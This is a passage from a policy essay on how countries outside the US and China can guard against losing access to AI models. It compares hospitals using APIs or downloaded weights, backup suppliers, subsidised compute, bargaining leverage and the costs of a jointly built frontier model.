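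Governments can use the same freedom to censor. Colville and colleagues cite cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates where local developers adapted Chinese models to censor human rights content or to promote a narrower view of those rights.

### Has adoption changed a formal standard?

There is no clear case yet of a formal AI standard whose content changed because an open-weight model became popular. Chinese companies were influencing the ITU before they had popular language models, and ISO/IEC 42001 came out more than a year before Chinese open models took the lead in downloads. The better examples of influence, such as GGUF, are all de facto standards.

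It may be too early to see an effect on standards. China took the lead in downloads in mid-2025, and an ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, so a standard proposed because of that lead might not appear until 2028. A convention that developed around open models could also become an ISO standard through the faster procedure that SPDX used. And if Alibaba earns more from Qwen's popularity, it can afford to send more engineers to standards committees.

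A link between adoption and votes would be harder to prove. Countries that use Qwen might start to support Chinese drafts at ISO, but many of them would probably also be buying Chinese telephone networks and borrowing from Chinese banks, and any of these could explain the votes. An objection from a national body would be stronger evidence if it objected because its own country's software, built on Qwen, could not meet the draft.

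For now, countries outside the leading powers can influence formal standards more by taking part in drafting them than by choosing a particular model. Kenya's vote on a draft from SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, would count the same whichever model Kenyan firms download, but the Kenya Bureau of Standards needs engineers with the time to read the draft and propose better text.

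## How countries can guard against losing access

A vote at ISO will not help Kenya if an American or Chinese company stops supplying the model that Kenyan hospitals use. Some of the ways governments can prepare for that require little more than an engineer's time, while the most ambitious, building a leading model jointly with other countries, might cost $500 billion.

### Two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals in Nairobi use AI to write up consultations and check prescriptions. One uses a closed model through an API, and the other runs an open-weight model on eight H100 chips that it owns.

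| Event | Hospital with an API | Hospital with downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| The provider closes the account or withdraws the model | Stops at once, unless a backup is ready | No effect |
| A new export rule covers the use of the model | Stops, perhaps without notice | No effect on its copy |
| A new export rule covers chips | Little direct effect | Works until chips fail or demand outgrows them |
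| Developers stop publishing weights | Keeps working, but the provider has fewer cheap rivals and can charge more | Keeps working, but with no better model to move to |

The order on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 combined the first two events. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so a hospital that had kept its system compatible with one of them could have switched back quickly.

If the hospital with its own chips runs a model that needs all eight, a single chip failure will stop the model. If each chip has a 5% chance of failing in a year, there is a one in three chance of this happening. Buying a ninth chip for $25,000 cuts the risk of the model stopping to about 7%. A hospital in Jakarta should buy the spare early, because the seller now needs an American licence. If either hospital rented its machines, it would also depend on the host and the host's government.

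The two systems also store patients' records in different places. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it. In *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, Ferrari points out that OpenAI could produce the conversations because they were on its servers. An American court would find it much harder to get records from a computer in a Nairobi basement.

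### How a downloaded model ages

The best open-weight models have averaged about 8 points behind the best closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index this year. If the best score keeps rising by about 14 points a year, an open-weight model that a hospital keeps unchanged for 18 months would fall another 21 points behind. The total gap would then be 29 points, more than three times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

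The frozen model does not get worse at writing up consultations. Its training data does not cover drugs approved later, but the hospital can supply an up-to-date list with each request. Being out of date matters more against opponents such as network attackers, who will use newer models to look for flaws and may find some that the old model misses.

API providers retire old models on their own schedule. A hospital that uses one of these models then has to test a replacement, whether or not it wanted to switch.

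Governments need to know which jobs require the best available model. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop, says that many national plans leave open which uses can rely on "good enough" AI. A health ministry, for example, might find that such AI is adequate for nearly all its work except defending its networks.

### Contracts and second suppliers

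A contract can require a provider to give notice before it retires a model or to pay compensation if the service fails, but it cannot stop the US government from intervening. Contracts also normally excuse a supplier that has to stop service to obey the law. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Sam Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives an example. Less than two weeks after Anthropic announced that it would extend access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreigners.

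The United States could itself guarantee access in return for commitments on safety and security. But the Stanford memo finds that other countries often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that without trust such guarantees matter less than mutual leverage.

*What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (Christoph, 2026) recommends that buyers ask for more modest terms: training for their own engineers, data and models they can move elsewhere, and source code in escrow, where a third party holds a copy. A hospital could probably get escrow for its records software, but a frontier developer is much less likely to let anyone abroad hold its weights.

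Christoph also recommends contracts with several suppliers, which let a buyer switch if it loses access to one, at a fraction of the cost of building a domestic system. The buyer can rely on a backup only if it has tested it. The hospital that uses an API could send 5% of its requests to a backup model all year. Because it pays by the token, this would add little to the bill, and the main expense would be paying staff to check the answers.

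A second supplier helps much less if the same government can stop both. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each American provider has a 2% chance a year of failing its customers for its own reasons, and that the US government has a 3% chance of cutting off all of them. A hospital with one American provider then has about a 5% chance of losing access in a year. Adding a second American provider only lowers this to about 3%. If the backup is instead in another country or on the hospital's own machines, and its risk of failing is also 5% but unrelated, the chance of losing both is about 0.25%.

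The US government restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, so using more than one American provider doesn't remove the risk of losing access. That shared risk may be hard to avoid. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers handle about 88% of American companies' API use in working products, though its author works for Reflection, which sells the open-weight alternative.

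### Hosting open weights at home

A downloaded model is the simplest independent backup. At four bits per weight, even Kimi K3 fits on an ordinary hard disk. A government that cannot afford the chips to run K3 could still keep a copy, along with its licence and the software it needs, and rent chips in an emergency.

Many governments already build on open weights. Consensus Drift describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 countries and territories outside the United States and China. The Chinese model family Qwen was the base for only one national model before 2025, then for one new model in each quarter of that year. Of those four new models, two were in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Emirati model, K2-Think, came out months after the UAE had announced a huge data-centre project with American companies, so the country was working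 with technology from both leading powers.

Critics say this swaps one dependency for another. The Centre for Future Generations makes that argument about Europe and Chinese models in *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*. An article in Lawfare compares free weights with the subsidised Chinese telephone equipment that Ethiopia installed two decades ago. Ethiopia came to depend on the network and needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain a stronger position.

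The comparison is only partly right, because a telephone network needs parts and repairs from its maker, whereas Qwen runs on Nvidia chips and a Kenyan engineer can maintain the software around it. The hospital can keep using the current model without Alibaba, but it depends on Alibaba for the next one. Its position would be closer to Ethiopia's if it had bought Qwen as a package with Alibaba's cloud service, Huawei's chips and Chinese engineers to run it.

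### Public computing power

India subsidises computing power for developers who cannot afford market prices. The IndiaAI Mission has a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore, about $1.25 billion, and computing is its largest expense. By late 2025 it offered about 38,000 chips to start-ups, researchers and public bodies for around ₹65, or 75 cents, per chip per hour. Running eight chips around the clock for a month costs about $4,300 at that price, compared with $17,300 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier.

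Most of the chips in India's subsidised computing programme are American designs. The abandoned Diffusion rule would have put India under a quota, and a future US administration could bring back something similar. Officials also have to choose who gets the subsidised computing hours.

European governments have spent more. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Chatham House, 2026) puts the EU's investment in a network of "AI Factories" at €20 billion. That is about 5% of the $500 billion planned for Stargate, a data-centre programme led by OpenAI and its partners. Europe will continue to depend on American cloud companies. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, which would require growth of 17–25% a year.

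The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a data centre a year late costs more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. It ranks the United States and the UAE as the most competitive places to build, largely because major projects move fastest there. Germany, which has the longest timelines, comes last. India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster, so simplifying permits might help it more than another subsidy.

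A small country can also spend too much. Christoph warns that a data centre that no laboratory uses brings little benefit and still runs up electricity bills. He notes that Jensen Huang, who has been telling governments since 2024 that every country must own the production of its own intelligence, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips they would need. Members of the African Union and ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, mostly negotiate separately with the same suppliers. Christoph suggests that the members of each bloc buy together, as EU countries already do for supercomputers.

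### What countries can bargain with

A country can also try to ensure that a supplier would lose something by cutting it off. The Stanford memo lists critical minerals, cheap energy, a large market and valuable local data as possible sources of leverage. It cautions that a country may be able to use this leverage only once, because suppliers will then look for alternatives.

Christoph uses the example of Japan, which makes many of the world's photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits on chips. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of photoresists and two other chemicals to South Korea. The restrictions cost the government nothing and put real pressure on Korean chipmakers, but the chipmakers found suppliers in Belgium, the United States and Taiwan. In 2024 a Japanese state-backed fund paid $6 billion for JSR, a leading photoresist maker. Christoph argues that the purchase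 added little to the power Japan already had through its export laws.

Energy is more widely available. Kenya has geothermal power, for example, and Brazil has large hydroelectric dams. But many countries want data centres, and a government that attracts one with a tax holiday and discounted electricity gives away most of what it could have traded. By Carnegie's estimates, a company should be willing to pay at least double American electricity prices to open a year sooner. A country that can approve a site quickly could therefore charge full price for power and also ask for something in return, such as a reserved share of the chips.

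The UAE has made the best-known deal. Chatham House describes the country as choosing alignment with the United States from a position of strength. In May 2025 the two countries announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large as its own. Few countries could afford to do the same. Having the chips on its own soil gives the UAE some security, but it still needs American licences to get more. War could also delay projects there, and Carnegie calculates that an 18-month delay would drop the UAE to fourth place in its ranking.

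Data can be a weaker asset than it looks. According to Christoph, generic datasets lose value as models come to need less data, while up-to-date health records, court archives and recordings of rare languages hold their value better. However, a ministry that keeps patients' records does not own them, and should not sell access to them as if it did.

An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that allies of the United States also help it compete with China and secure continued access to frontier AI in return. Securing that access would be hard, according to the essay, because it is unclear what Britain, for example, could do if the United States refused to provide it.

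In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the competition economist Cristina Caffarra argues that tying European industry to American laboratories would only deepen the laboratories' hold over it. She is answering Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks Europe could combine its industrial data and expertise with American models. The underlying question is which side could leave more easily after five years. A German factory that has rebuilt its production around one American model has more to lose than the American company does. The factory is in a better position if it keeps its own data and has tested a second model.

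### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that the right strategy depends on two things nobody can predict well: how fast frontier AI improves, and the "frontier premium", or how far the top models are ahead of free or cheap ones. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap gives four scenarios.

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | What holds up | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
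| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Control of something the leading AI companies need | Contracts without leverage; relying only on open weights |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Open weights, plenty of chips, and staff who can put new models to use quickly | Slow public programmes |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiated access for the most important uses; perhaps a joint model | Waiting for open models to catch up |
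| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Several cheap suppliers and good local adaptation | An expensive joint model |

The advice on leverage in a Chokepoint World comes from Carnegie, and the other entries follow from the costs and weak points of each strategy. In this scenario, a few companies build systems that nobody can copy, and the United States has the means and the motive to ration them. Winter-Levy and colleagues think finding leverage in the supply chain is worthwhile in almost every future, and most valuable in the dangerous ones. The Netherlands already has leverage because the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Kenya has nothing comparable and would have to rely on friendly countries or older models.

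The world currently looks most like the Transform or Die scenario. The best score on Epoch AI's index is rising quickly, and on most tests open models are less than a year behind the best models. But the US government restricted two companies' models in June 2026, before the gap became large. A country can therefore lose access to the best models in any of the four scenarios, though the loss does less harm when a good open model is available.

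A small gap also favours governments that concentrate on using AI well. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments. The Tony Blair Institute similarly expects most of AI's economic value to come from deploying models rather than building them. Both arguments assume that countries can still get good models from others.

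### Acting together when fewer models are open

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep a meaningful choice over the technology they use. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026) is about the supply of models. It was prompted by Beijing's draft export controls, which CNAS sees as a potential shift in China's long support for openness.

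Cooperation between countries becomes much more valuable if companies stop publishing good weights, because each country would be left with an ageing copy and few could afford to train a replacement. While companies keep publishing, a country can manage fairly well alone, as Singapore has done by adapting one foreign model after another.

National projects depend on only a few suppliers. Llama and Qwen account for more than half of the base models named in the index that Consensus Drift analyses. Meta has kept its latest flagship model closed, and Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach to Qwen. Mistral is the obvious European alternative, but no new national model based on it was announced between March and December 2025.

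Analysts disagree about what Beijing will do. On 1 October, Fedasiuk predicted in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* (2026) that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column published after the draft controls, argues that Beijing is showing that it can shut off the supply but is not doing so. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November fits the second view better, but it was one release under rules that were not yet final, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing will allow in 2028.

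Countries can act together without building a model. They could buy AI as a group, or promise to buy some of it from each other, so that a Canadian or Korean company had enough customers to stay in business. According to the Stanford memo, a "third stack", separate from the American and Chinese ones, could work only if a coalition agreed on common standards for buying and using AI. The memo predicts serious difficulties, since each member would prefer the others to bear the cost and Washington could offer members separate deals. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) favours small groups of countries whose strengths complement each other. Small groups would also mean fewer governments to persuade.

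Taylor and Tan (2025) propose that middle powers build shared public AI, starting with problems for which good data and technology already exist and where each member gains more from cooperating than it gives up. A shared medical model for East African languages might meet these conditions, but it is much harder for a frontier model to meet them.

### Would a joint model stay close to the frontier?

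In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a group of democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build frontier AI. Of this, $275–300 billion would pay for about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them, which would use 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. Buying roughly half of the members' existing AI industry, including companies such as Mistral and Cohere, would cost another $25 billion. Leicht warns that the chip figures could be well off, though probably not by a factor of ten. He also says the essay can be read either as a plan or as proof that the plan would never work.

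He thinks the most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia. Their economies together produce about $25 trillion a year, so the project would cost 0.5% of their combined GDP each year. This is a lot for a technology project but much less than the 3.5% of GDP that NATO countries have promised to spend on core defence.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. They find that pooled computing power, including what European and other countries have already planned, would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But they say keeping up as the frontier advances would probably take significantly more investment.

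The table assumes that the best closed model gains 14 points a year and that the best open one stays 8 points behind it.

| Model | Points behind the frontier if open releases continue | Points behind if they stopped two years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Best downloadable model | 8 | 36 |
| Joint model, always six months behind | 7 | 7 |
| Joint model, always a year behind | 14 | 14 |
| Joint model that once matched the frontier, with no successor for two years | 28 | 28 |

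If open releases continue, a joint model that stays six months behind the frontier scores one point higher than a free one, and a model a year behind scores lower. At 14 points a year, the joint project would have to stay within about seven months of the frontier to beat the free model. Epoch AI's direct measure puts open models four months behind, so by that measure the project would have to stay within four months. If open releases have stopped, even a joint model a year behind scores 22 points higher than the best downloadable model. The project therefore mostly protects members against the end of open releases, and it does so only if they keep replacing the model.

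There is not much evidence that these countries could keep models of their own near the frontier. Leicht points out that companies with far more experience have struggled to do so, and that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic. He also thinks governments can move quickly in a crisis, citing Germany, which built terminals for imported gas within ten months in 2022. But staying near the frontier requires a better model every few months, while a gas terminal does not need replacing that often.

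The United States could also interfere. The group would need American export licences for the 3 million chips unless it found another supplier. Leicht expects the United States to offer individual members good terms to leave. If each of the three members had a 10% chance of leaving in any year, the chance of all three staying for four years would be 28%. Leicht suggests that members irreversibly hand over most of their money and staff at the start.

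Kenya and Indonesia would probably be customers of such a project rather than members. Under Leicht's proposal, other countries could pay for guaranteed access one level below the members', without full voting rights. That would give a hospital in Nairobi another supplier, but that supplier could still cut it off. The hospital's access would be much more secure if the group published the weights, although countries that had paid nothing would then get the model too.

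A cheaper project could aim to build a good open model several months behind the best, which is what the world would lose if Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October, 3% of Leicht's total. But a new team would need longer to learn the work, and if Chinese developers have stayed close partly by distilling American models, a group of American allies might not be able to do the same.

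The group could commit the $500 billion gradually. Christoph recommends small, staged bets, each with a date for renewing or closing it. The members could spend $15 billion on a first model and test it on private benchmarks against the best open and closed models. If the model were a year behind the frontier while Moonshot and Alibaba were still publishing better ones for free, the members could stop there and keep the chips for their hospitals and universities.
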